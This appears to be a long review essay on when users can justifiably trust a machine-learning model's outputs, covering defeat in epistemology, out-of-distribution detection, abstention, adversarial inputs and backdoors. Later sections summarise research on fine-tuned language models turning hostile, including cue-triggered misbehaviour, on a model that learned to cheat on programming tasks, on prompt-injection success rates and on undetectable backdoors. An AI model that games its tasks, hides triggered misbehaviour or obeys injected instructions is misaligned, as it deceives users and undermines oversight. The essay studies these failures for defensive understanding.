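How the doctor learned of the failure also matters. If a hundred hospitals use the detector and their failures are otherwise independent, at least one is almost certain to report a failure whether or not the fault is shared, so learning only that some hospital had one leaves the chance of a shared fault at about 20%. The number of failures would be much more informative, since on these figures about 90 hospitals would fail if the fault were shared and about 20 if it weren't.

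The swap test can mislead too, because pasting can leave visible edges that cause errors even in a good detector. This is why DeGrave and colleagues compared their marker swaps with random patches. The test would also miss a fault in how the detector processes the lungs, such as classifying all cloudiness as Covid. The 90% chance of a drop therefore depends on the assumption that a shared fault would involve the background.

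Still, changing the image and checking the answer is better than only looking at which features the model uses. In a simple example from Vandenburgh, a program has to say whether x is 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy, where y is an irrelevant feature that is also 0 or 1, and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. When x and y are both 1, a map of influential features could reasonably highlight y, even though changing y never changes the answer and the program is always right. With real data, it can also be unclear whether a feature is irrelevant. Grote and colleagues point out that, outside textbook cases, it can be hard to tell whether relying on a statistical relationship helps or harms a model in new settings.

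### Directions, definitions and insecure code

Experiments with generative models, which produce text or other sequences, show that a model can succeed at one task and fail at related ones, though people often expect a language model to succeed at both.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa and colleagues, 2024) tested transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, that had learned to give directions in Manhattan from example routes. Some had learned from the shortest routes between two places, others from random walks through the streets. The researchers then forced random detours by sometimes replacing the model's next turn with another legal one. The share of valid routes was as follows:

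| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, a route of 37 turns has a 31% chance of at least one detour. If the routes were about that long, nearly every detour ruined the directions of the model trained on shortest routes.

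This model's ordinary directions were reliable, since 99% of them were valid, even though it failed on detours. People can also know their way to work and get lost when a street is closed. The failures on detours undermine the belief that the model could give such good directions only if it had something like a complete street map, so that belief is no longer a reason to trust it to reroute traffic. The random-walk model did much better on detours, so the weakness isn't common to all transformers and depends on the range of routes in the training data.

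*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) looked for the cause of such failures. Its test forced the least likely legal move three quarters of the time, as long as the destination remained within reach. Over 10,000 rides, the model reached its destination on 63.6%, made an illegal move on 25.6% and stopped in the wrong place on 10.7%. The study traces failures to the model's internal record of its position, which became weaker on long, unlikely rides far from the destination. One forced move didn't immediately disrupt this record, and correcting the record helped the model recover. If that explanation is right, a failure after many detours is weak evidence against the same model's directions on an ordinary ride. Researchers still use the Manhattan test to compare training methods, as in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), because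 it reveals failures that are hard to detect by checking only the next step.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) tested whether seven language models could use the concepts they could define. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models defined them correctly about 94% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they misjudged whether something was an example of it in more than a quarter of cases, where guessing would be wrong half the time. One model correctly explained a rhyme scheme and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

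People have uneven skills too. Native speakers use grammar they can't explain, and students recite definitions they can't apply. But teachers know roughly how often a student who can define a term can also use it, and they design exams accordingly. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam for people is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways people do. Their results are a good reason not to infer correct use from a correct definition, but they are no reason to distrust the definitions, which were nearly always right. The error rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may well do better.

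In other experiments, training that was meant to change one behaviour changed many. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 examples in which it answered coding requests with insecure code and gave no warning. On a set of unrelated questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect almost disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a security class. The wider misbehaviour therefore depended partly on whether the insecure code looked like a betrayal of the user.

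In another version of the experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a certain cue appeared in the request. The model then misbehaved on unrelated questions when the cue was present, but almost never when it was absent. A fault can therefore affect many topics but appear only in one setting, and a test without the cue would miss it.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports a similar result from Anthropic, without training on insecure code. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also began to misbehave in other ways. Safety training on ordinary conversations corrected its behaviour in conversations but not when it carried out tasks by itself as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, though the model still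 cheated. As with the security class, the spread depended on what the context implied about the original behaviour.

These are good reasons to take a shared fault seriously when a model deceives its users or sabotages their work, but much weaker reasons to suspect one after an ordinary mistake. If a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word, that mistake gives its user little reason to doubt what it says about history. Betley and colleagues selected their questions, most of the answers were still acceptable, and the researchers in both studies set out to produce the fault.

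### When the news defeats a justification

A defeater is information that removes or weakens a person's justification for a belief. In *The Structure of Defeat*, Graham and Lyons credit the philosopher John Pollock with distinguishing rebutting from undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, such as a negative laboratory test for a patient the detector has flagged. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the grounds for the belief don't support it. If the failure at B is a defeater for a doctor at A, it must be an undercutting one, because it isn't direct evidence about whether a patient at A has Covid.

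Defeaters are awkward for reliabilists. In an example from *Reliabilism and Defeat*, Una and Bianca each measure the temperature on Mars with a reliable thermometer and believe the reading. Bianca then takes a second reading that disagrees with the first, and ignores it. Una's belief still seems justified and Bianca's doesn't, even though both would be wrong in exactly the same circumstances. Two doctors at A could be in a similar position if they believed the same positive result and only one had heard about B, since the detector is equally accurate for both.

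Some reliabilists conclude that defeat is impossible, or rarer than it seems. The paper instead compares Bianca's belief with others that people hold while ignoring a conflicting reading, and only about half of those are true. On this approach, we should compare the informed doctor with others who keep trusting a detector after learning that it failed elsewhere. Those with a good record from their own hospital, like the doctor at A, will be right about as often as before, so the news doesn't defeat their belief. At hospital C, which has no record, we should expect 66% of positive results to be right, down from 76% before the news. If justification required 70%, the news would defeat the belief there.

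The paper adds a condition so that good evidence a person ignores can't justify their belief. The belief must be likely to be true given how the person formed it, and also given everything else in their mind, for much the same reason in both cases. Suppose someone believes that a coin will land heads about half the time because it is fair, and then sees it alternate strictly between heads and tails. Their evidence still supports the prediction, but no longer because the coin is fair. If they keep believing the prediction for that reason, they aren't justified.

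A doctor at hospital A who trusts positive results because "the detector examines the lungs" would lose that reason on learning that it responds to letter markers, even though the results would still be right 83% of the time. The doctor could instead justify trusting them by the detector's record at A, for as long as the hospital keeps the same machines and markers.

Learning the cause of a failure can also restore trust. If the detector failed at B because of SARS, and it can distinguish Covid from other common lung diseases, the doctor at A only has to check that SARS is still rare there. This works only if the explanation is correct and the user can check for the cause. A doctor can easily find out how many patients have SARS, but someone using a route planner can't see whether the planner's internal record of its position has become weak.

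Even a false report can be a defeater. In another of the paper's examples, someone looks at a red wall, and a reliable friend wrongly says that the lighting would make any wall look red. The wall is red, but the person is not justified in continuing to believe so despite the friend's report. Likewise, a credible but false report that the detector relies on letter markers would give the doctor at C a reason to stop trusting positive results until someone had tested the claim by swapping the markers on a few X-rays.

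## Whether a user can tell that an output comes from a failing setting

Doctors can work around the Covid detector's failures only if they can tell when they are in a setting where it fails. The drug does 2 units of good to a Covid patient and 3 units of harm to anyone else. Per 1,000 patients at each hospital, giving it to everyone with a positive result gains about 133 units at hospital A and loses 128 at hospital B. Doctors who know which hospital has the SARS patients can use the drug at A and order more tests at B. If nobody knows, they have to treat positive results at both hospitals alike. About 60% of those results are right, and using the drug on all of them gains only about 5 units in total, so the doctors hardly benefit from A's results even though these are as accurate as before.

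When a user can't tell which setting an output comes from, how much they should doubt it depends on how common the failing setting is. If one hospital in a hundred is like B, a doctor who can't tell which kind they work at should still expect 83% of positive results to be right, less than a percentage point below the figure for A alone.

### Whether the boundary has to be known

Externalists, who include process reliabilists, hold that facts a person has no access to can help justify a belief. On this view, for trust in an output to be justified, the user has to be using the model in a setting where it works, but doesn't have to know where the boundary between working and failing settings is.

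Philosophers who require access disagree. In Laurence BonJour's 1980 example, Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against having this power. It leads him to believe, correctly, that the US president is in New York. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified, because from Norman's point of view it would be an accident if it were true. A doctor at A who trusts the detector without asking where it works is a little like Norman, although the doctor has read a test report.

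Any requirement that users know whether an output can be trusted must have a limit. If a warning system tells the doctor which X-rays the detector can handle, the doctor needs a reason to think the warning system works at A, and then a reason to trust that reason.

Still, a warning system can help on either view. If a warning appears whenever the truck in a picture is overturned, the user has different evidence for overturned trucks than for upright ones. Believing outputs that come without a warning is then a separate process, and its error rate is something a reliabilist can measure and a user can know.

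### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors are programs that flag inputs unlike a model's training data. Suppose 1% of inputs come from a failing setting, and a detector flags 90% of these and 5% of all others:

| Per 10,000 inputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| From the failing setting | 90 | 10 |
| From elsewhere | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms (15%) are correct. Of the 9,415 inputs that raise no alarm, 10 (about 0.1%) come from the failing setting. An alarm is therefore a reason to check an output, but not to assume that it is wrong. When there is no alarm, the input is about a tenth as likely to come from the failing setting as it was before the check.

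The gain in accuracy is smaller. If the model is right 60% of the time in the failing setting and 98% of the time elsewhere, it makes 238 errors in all, an error rate of 2.4%. It still makes about 192 errors on the inputs that pass, a rate of 2.0%, because most of its errors come from ordinary settings.

Real detectors often do much worse than this. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examine two common kinds for image classifiers. A confidence-based detector flags an input if the highest probability the classifier gives to any answer is too low. A distance-based detector calculates the average and spread of the classifier's internal features for each class of training images, and flags an input whose features are far from every class. Developers often compare detectors at the threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar images,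 the same false-alarm rate as in the table. At that threshold, confidence-based detectors missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average. If a detector catches 40 of the 100 failing inputs instead of 90, about 7% of its alarms are right, and 0.6% of the inputs that pass come from the failing setting.

Li and colleagues argue that better scoring rules won't solve the problem, because neither kind of detector measures whether an input comes from somewhere new. A classifier that has only learned to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an airplane a dog if the airplane has the features that distinguish dogs from cats. They also trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and tested whether a distance-based detector could tell images of dogs from the familiar images. Its AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ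 from cats. Training has likewise not required our Covid detector to learn how SARS differs from Covid.

False alarms have a similar cause. A classifier may have low confidence in any one label for a photograph that shows several objects, even though its training data include many such photographs. *CORE*, a 2026 paper on a new detector, says that confidence-based methods cannot detect unfamiliar images that receive confident outputs. It also reports that the performance of distance-based methods varies the most across types of network.

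A classifier can be trained with an extra category for "anything else", but its developers need to know already what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. The network put bottles and cans in the extra category, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Developers who know what to expect could add those inputs to the training data instead, as a hospital could with SARS if it knew the disease was coming.

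A model can also be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones, so detecting unfamiliar inputs is not quite the same as detecting errors. Li and colleagues report that confidence-based detectors missed over 95% of the examples in one unfamiliar collection of sentence pairs. But that collection contains the same kind of question as the training data, only about different sentences, so the model may answer many of them correctly. The hip-fracture model, meanwhile, missed more of the subtle fractures than of the obvious ones, even though subtle fractures were not unfamiliar inputs.

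Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that an algorithm that sees only familiar data can't learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar data if the two may overlap, in the sense of approaching the best possible performance as the data accumulate. For example, if an X-ray could equally come from a Covid or a SARS patient, the right decision depends on how common each disease is, but the training data contain no information about SARS. Even without overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn such detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

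These theorems rule out a detector that works in all circumstances, but a detector can still work well in some. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable under extra conditions, for example when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, weaken the definition of learning so that a single guarantee no longer has to hold uniformly, which turns several of the negative results positive. This is of limited practical help to a hospital, which would not know in advance how much data its own case needs.

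### Scoring a single prediction

Other methods try to estimate directly whether a particular prediction is right. Many treat a prediction as more trustworthy if the training data contain many similar cases (the density principle) and if the model was right about those cases (the local fit principle).

Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, designed a version that hospitals can use without access to the training data:

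1. For density, train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each training case and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar cases well, so flag any new case with a large reconstruction error.
2. For local fit, make artificial cases by adding random noise to the training cases. Label each one "reliable" if the original model was accurate enough on its nearest training cases.
3. Train a second model to predict these labels, and give hospitals the autoencoder and the second model.

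In a simulation, the autoencoder flagged 938 of 1,200 unfamiliar cases, or 78%, with a threshold that let 98% of familiar validation cases pass. The local-fit step used the five nearest training cases and required 85% accuracy, so the model had to be right about all five. This step can overestimate local accuracy because models are often more accurate on their training cases than on new ones.

The test on real patients is harder to interpret. Peracchio and colleagues trained a model to predict the progression of multiple sclerosis, using only patients who were diagnosed within 500 days. They then tested it on 202 patients, 165 of whom had waited longer, and used only the method's density step, an autoencoder. The autoencoder flagged 140 patients, and the model did considerably better on the other 62. But at least three quarters of those 62 had also waited more than 500 days, so the autoencoder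 must have flagged more than half of the 37 patients who were diagnosed within 500 days. The score seems to have separated patients more by how hard their progression was to predict than by how long their diagnosis took. That may be more useful to a doctor, but it is a different result from detecting unfamiliar delays, and it comes from one small group of patients. The method also flagged all five patients who were not white.

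Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, borrow from epistemology. Their classifier looks for training cases within a fixed distance of the new input, both in the input itself and in the network's internal features. If all of these cases have the predicted label, the output is "I know". If only some do, it is "I may know", and if none do, or no cases are nearby, it is "I don't know". Every output is "I don't know" if the distance is tiny and "I may know" if it is huge. Virani and colleagues count a justified belief as knowledge whether or not it is true, so "I know" can come with a wrong answer.

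*Estimating Pointwise Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Context* (Correia, 2025) compared such methods on three health-care tasks. Predictions rated highly by methods that used both principles generally had lower error rates than those rated highly by methods that used only one.

At hospital B, however, both principles could fail together. If SARS looks like Covid on an X-ray, a SARS patient's image is close to many training images from Covid patients, which the detector classified correctly. The density is then high, the local fit is good, and the classifier of Virani and colleagues would output "I know". All these scores depend on the training data, so they can't reveal a disease missing from that data unless it looks different on an X-ray.

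### The heart patients whose risk the score got wrong

The GRACE score estimates the chance that a patient will die within six months of an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or related emergency). It performs well overall. Wang, Shen and colleagues, in *Comparative accuracy of risk prediction models for mortality in acute coronary syndrome*, describe it as highly accurate and better than three alternatives, though based on a limited number of studies. Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, looked for patients whose risk it predicts poorly, using records from 43,063 patients, about 7% of whom died.

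Their method compares the GRACE score with another estimate based on the same training data:

1. Take the averages and correlations of the patients' characteristics, separately for those who died and those who survived.
2. Use these to simulate at least a million patients of each kind, and calculate every simulated patient's GRACE risk.
3. For a real patient with GRACE risk r, use Bayes' theorem to work out how often simulated patients with that risk die.
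4. The unreliability score is the difference between the two estimates, U = |P(death | r) − r|.

For instance, if GRACE gives a patient a 40% risk of death and 55% of simulated patients with that result die, U is 0.15. In the 1% of patients with the highest U values (above 0.11), GRACE underestimated the risk of death, and it had significantly larger errors and a significantly lower AUC than for everyone else. *Toward Clinically Useful AI*, a post about the study, describes GRACE's performance in this group as close to random guessing. Its performance among the other 99% remained in line with earlier results.

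GRACE's average performance hides a small group of patients for whom it fails. But the formula for the unreliability score uses only a patient's GRACE risk, so two patients with the same risk always get the same score. The method therefore flags certain ranges of predicted risk rather than certain kinds of patient. This could explain part of the low AUC, since any model has trouble ranking patients whose predicted risks are close together, but it would not explain why GRACE underestimated how many flagged patients died.

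The evidence also comes from few patients. Myers and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of about 5,900 patients from those who had not contributed to the GRACE score, so the worst 1% of each sample was about 59 people. A second test used a model that predicts strokes in hospital, on a data set with only 85 strokes. The AUC again fell for the worst 1%, but the increase in error was not statistically significant.

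Myers and colleagues also tried the trust score, which compares a patient's distance from training cases that had the predicted outcome with the distance from those that had the other outcome. GRACE did about as well in the 1% of patients with the lowest trust scores as in the rest, so this measure of similarity to past cases didn't find the group in which GRACE fails. They also warn that only a high unreliability score is informative. Doctors can use a high score as a reason to gather more information. A low score doesn't show that a prediction is reliable, because the two estimates can agree and both be wrong, for example when the recorded characteristics don't distinguish the patients who will die.

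### Declining to answer

A system can act on a warning by withholding the answer, which is called abstention. In the usual version, the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Raising the threshold normally means fewer answers and a smaller share of errors among them, so the developers have to choose between cases answered and errors made. (Conformal prediction offers a middle course, a set of several answers.)

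The improvement may not reach the people who need it. Suppose a model makes predictions for two groups and then withholds its 200 least confident answers:

| | Answers before | Right | Answers after | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 900 | 855 (95%) | 740 | 730 (99%) |
| Small group | 100 | 60 (60%) | 60 | 33 (55%) |
| All | 1,000 | 915 (92%) | 800 | 763 (95%) |

When a model withholds its less confident answers, accuracy can rise overall but fall in a small group where the model is often confident and wrong. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real models. Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five of their data sets, which had known shortcuts, such as drains and other devices on chest X-rays. When the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst-served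 group fell as the model abstained more. On a task about the logical relation between two sentences, withholding half of the answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group, but from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

Confidence can mislead users when a model relies on a shortcut. A program that identifies birds by their backgrounds will be as confident about a gull over land as about a warbler over land, and will get the gull wrong. Jones and colleagues found that letting models abstain when their confidence was low improved accuracy in every group if the models were first trained to be about equally accurate across groups. But this training requires developers to know the groups, so they already know roughly where the boundary between reliable and unreliable settings is.

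The choice of confidence measure also affects how evenly a model answers across groups and how often it is wrong. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three general models that match pictures with descriptions, setting confidence thresholds so that the models answered for about 80% of bird photographs. When confidence was the gap between the two highest scores, the least-answered group got answers 13 to 22 percentage points less often than average. Using the top score alone reduced that difference to 4 to 6 points but raised overall error by about 2 points. On photographs of objects in six kinds of surroundings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst surroundings by 5 to 7 points, so a developer can't assume that a measure that is fair for one task will be fair for another.

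A model can abstain at similar rates across some groups and different rates across others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether students will answer a question correctly, with a target of 20% abstention. The rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender, but rose from 15–18% for the youngest students to 22–29% for the oldest. Whether an uneven rate harms anyone depends on what happens after the model abstains. A patient whose X-ray goes to an experienced radiologist may be better off than one who gets an automatic answer, while a traveller may just have to wait if a face matcher abstains.

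### What abstention can guarantee

A model that must always answer can't have a low error rate on completely arbitrary inputs, because they may all come from places where it fails. As *Learning When to Stop* (2026) puts the choice, a guarantee against arbitrary shifts requires either assumptions or a willingness not to answer everywhere. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave the first substantial guarantee for systems that may abstain. Their algorithm uses labelled training examples and a batch of test inputs without answers:

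1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Search for an alternative classifier of the same type that agrees with it on almost all the training inputs but disagrees on many of the test inputs.
3. Decline to answer every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such alternative is left.

One possible rule classifies SARS X-rays at hospital B as Covid, and another classifies them as "no Covid". The two rules agree on nearly all the training data from hospital A, where SARS is rare, but disagree on many X-rays from B. The algorithm would therefore decline to answer for the SARS patients, even though nobody had labelled any of their X-rays. It detects that the training data don't determine the answer, and doesn't use confidence to do so.

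Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

share of training-type inputs declined + share of test inputs answered wrongly ≤ ε.

Up to logarithmic factors, ε shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension of the type of classifier. A tenfold improvement therefore takes about a hundred times as many examples under an arbitrary shift, compared with about ten times as many without a shift, where the error shrinks in proportion to d/n. A follow-up, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), achieves roughly the d/n rate when each abstention carries a fixed penalty.

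The guarantee has conditions:

- The right answer for a given input must be the same in training and in use. This fails if some X-rays are truly ambiguous between Covid and SARS.
- Some classifier of the chosen type must be right about every input. If even the best one is wrong 1% of the time, no method can guarantee a total much below the square root of that, around 10%.
- The test inputs must be available as a batch, and the algorithm needs a procedure for finding the best-fitting classifier. For many simple types of classifier, finding it is computationally very hard.

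The formula gives wrong answers as a share of all test inputs, including the declined ones. If ε is 1% and the system declines 95% of the inputs at a new hospital, up to a fifth of the answers it gives could be wrong. There is also no fixed limit on how many inputs it declines, and it may decline them all if they have nothing in common with the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against the method where uneven refusals would be harmful, as with programs that classify faces by gender, and recommend collecting more varied training data instead.

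### Rejecting a whole batch

Users can sometimes detect a shift from a batch of outputs when they could not from any single case. The Covid detector gives about 114 positive results per 1,000 patients at A and 201 at B. Chance alone would rarely move the figure by more than 20, so the staff at B could tell within weeks that something had changed, even if each SARS patient's X-ray looked like ordinary Covid. They could not tell what had changed, since a wave of Covid would also raise the figure.

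Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) formalized the idea of testing a whole batch in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. Their algorithm takes labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs, and either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and supplies a classifier. With high probability, the classifier's error on the test distribution must be at most ε if the algorithm accepts, and the algorithm must accept if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. It may reject after a harmless shift, so a rejection doesn't prove that the classifier would have failed.

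One of their algorithms compares moments, which are averages of the features and of products of several features. If any moment in the test set differs too much from its value in training, the algorithm rejects the test set. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses that as the classifier. Matching moments are enough because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average must be nearly the same on the training and test sets.

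The theory makes strong assumptions about the training data but none about how the test inputs are distributed. In most of the results, the training inputs follow a bell curve in every direction or consist of independent coin flips, and the right answers follow a simple rule, such as a weighted sum compared with a cut-off. If no single rule fits both the training and the test data, the error guarantee weakens accordingly. Certification can also take far longer than learning. For rules based on convex regions in d dimensions, known algorithms can learn in time that grows roughly like 2 to the power √d, but certifying the result on a new test set takes time that grows like 2 to a power proportional to d. With 100 features, ignoring constants, learning takes about a thousand steps and certification about 10³⁰.

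In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that, without assumptions about the distributions, rejecting a whole batch of inputs and picking out the bad ones are computationally equivalent tasks. When a batch algorithm rejects, it has found some difference between the training and test inputs. Applying it repeatedly divides the possible inputs into regions. A learner can then decline to answer where test inputs are far more common than training inputs, and use the batch algorithm's classifiers in the regions where that algorithm accepts.

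The equivalence means that known obstacles to rejecting single inputs also apply to rejecting batches. Even for a weighted sum with a cut-off, an efficient method that works for all training distributions would solve a problem that learning theorists have been unable to solve for decades. Klivans and colleagues also showed that an efficient method exists if the learner can get the right answers to inputs of its own choice before it sees the test set. A hospital could do something similar by having experts label some carefully chosen X-rays, but not if the algorithm needs labels for X-rays that don't belong to any real patient.

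### Language models and the difficulty of a question

People who use a language model have no list of hospitals or bird habitats to go by. They can use a question's difficulty to judge how likely an error is, but they can't assume, as we do with people, that a model that solves hard problems will get easy ones right. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this on several families of models. Questions that people found easy were usually easier for the models too, but even on the easiest questions the models made some errors, and people could not be relied on to spot them.

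They also found that early models often avoided a question, while larger models with more training to follow instructions tended to give a plausible wrong answer instead. Suppose an old model answers 40 questions out of 100 correctly, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while a new one answers 70 correctly, avoids 2 and gets 28 wrong. The old model avoided two thirds of the questions it could not answer correctly, and the new one avoided only 7%. The new model is much more useful, but its user sees fewer signs of trouble. The models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date, but a more accurate model can still have errors that are harder to notice.

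Newer measurements show that a user can also miss failures by testing a model only once. *Beyond accuracy* reports a test in which twelve language models each ran three times as tools for automating medical assessment. Most were highly accurate when they completed the task, but several that were flawless on one run failed outright on another. A model that completes two runs in three has a 67% chance of looking perfect in a single test, but only a 30% chance of completing three runs in a row. The same paper cites a re-evaluation of leading models in which, in 83% of cases, a single-run ranking reversed at least one pair of models relative to the majority result of three runs.

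A user can see that something went wrong when a run fails outright, but a wrong answer in fluent prose gives no such sign. The model's written reasoning can sometimes serve as a warning, as it did for the computer-security answers that Fedorova and colleagues examined.

### Whether people heed the boundary

Even a correct warning helps only if people act on it. In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin ran a randomised experiment in which people made decisions with a model's help. Without a warning, participants relied on the model more for unfamiliar kinds of case than for familiar ones, even though models are more likely to fail on unfamiliar cases. One possible reason is that people also find these cases harder and so accept help more readily. Telling participants that the model might do worse on some data reduced their over-reliance, but showing them the data distribution and the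 model's performance did not seem to help. If this holds for doctors, a plain warning beside a patient's result would help more than a chart of the training data.

Chemists have long experience with stating a model's limits beforehand. They use statistical models to predict properties such as toxicity from a compound's structure, and in 2004 the member countries of the OECD agreed that a model for regulatory use should have "a defined domain of applicability". One common way to define the domain is leverage, which measures how far a compound is from the centre of the training data, allowing for the correlations between its measured features:

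h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

Here x lists the new compound's features, with a 1 added for the constant term, and X is the table of the same figures for the training compounds. A common limit is 3(p + 1)/n for p features and n training compounds, which is three times the average for the training compounds. With 5 features and 90 training compounds, the limit is 0.2. A prediction for a compound above the limit is an extrapolation, and the chemist should treat it with caution.

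Unlike most of the methods above, this gives users a boundary they can check before running the model. But it is still a density method and has the same weakness. A compound can be well inside the limit yet contain a toxic chemical group that none of the five features measures, much as a SARS patient's X-ray can look like an ordinary Covid X-ray.

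## Failing settings chosen by an attacker or hidden from tests

At hospital B, the number of SARS patients depended on how the disease was spreading, so a doctor could count them to estimate the damage from the detector's errors. But people who profit from a model's errors can look for inputs on which it fails and submit those. Averaging over ordinary cases then no longer gives an estimate of the risk, because attackers decide how common the failing inputs are.

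Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans. It approves 600 of 1,000 honest applications, and 570 of those borrowers repay. Then some people who don't intend to repay learn how to word an application so that the model always approves it.

| Manipulated applications | Approvals | Approved borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 95% |
| 50 | 650 | 88% |
| 300 | 900 | 63% |

The model is equally accurate on honest applications in all three rows, so a test on them would give the same score each time. Refusals are as trustworthy as before, since people have no reason to alter their own applications to get refused.

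### How likely an attack is

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong output. Vandenburgh cites a method that can change an image classifier's answer by altering a single pixel. He argues that users can still gain knowledge from a model with this weakness, because human judgement has it too. People can't always tell a convincing lie from the truth, or a disguised mule from a zebra. Visitors to an ordinary zoo can still know that they are looking at a zebra, though they couldn't at a zoo known for disguising mules.

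On this view, attacks undermine trust in a model only if they are likely where it is used, because only errors that could easily have happened make a belief unsafe. The bank can therefore rely on approvals if nobody manipulates applications. If it receives 300 manipulated ones, it can't know that an approval is correct, even when the applicant is honest.

Vandenburgh adds that securing a system against attackers can be an alternative to making the model robust. A hospital, for example, might send X-rays straight from the machine to the detector. But he concedes that some systems have to accept inputs from anyone. Social media companies, for example, can't easily secure posts against manipulation, and the people behind automated accounts have reason to develop better ways to avoid detection.

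This concession matters a great deal, because the likelihood of an attack depends on the reward. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability s and pays R, someone who cares only about money will try it when

sR > c.

An attack that costs €50 and has a 10% chance of success is worthwhile only if success pays more than €500. A bank that raises its loan limit from €400 to €40,000 can therefore make attacks likely without changing the model. The model's record on small loans would then be a poor guide to its future reliability, even if that record included no attacks. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because a liar has to convince each listener separately. An input that fools one copy of a deterministic model will fool every identical copy, so an attacker can profit from one discovery many times.

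Vandenburgh could accept all this, since his claim is only about how likely attacks are. But to judge that likelihood, users of an open system have to predict what attackers will do, which is harder than counting SARS patients.

Developers can reduce s. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that an AI agent reads while working for a user. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks. The average chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

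The number of attempts matters because attackers can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% in 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and 200 attempts would succeed about 69% of the time. In practice the chance varies between settings. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which show that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance, that figure would have passed 95% after 16 attempts, so some attacks on the graphical interface must have been much less likely to succeed than others. An attacker can concentrate on the attacks most likely to succeed, and may also invent ones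 that no tester has tried.

### Backdoors

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a planted cue appears in its input. The language model that misbehaved only when its request contained a certain cue did the same, but whoever plants a backdoor also keeps the cue secret.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The model is accurate on the applications the bank held back for testing. But the company has planted a backdoor, and for a fee it tells customers how to change a few digits of their application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

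They prove that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The result depends on how much the inspector can see:

| What the inspector can see | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for inputs of the inspector's choice (black-box) | Any model | One-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
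| All the weights and training data (white-box) | Networks trained on random Fourier features, which have one hidden layer of random weights | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |

They prove a similar white-box result for another simple kind of network, under a different assumption. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls the existence of one-way functions the minimal cryptographic assumption. The lattice problems underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, so an inspector who could efficiently find the white-box backdoor based on them could also break that encryption.

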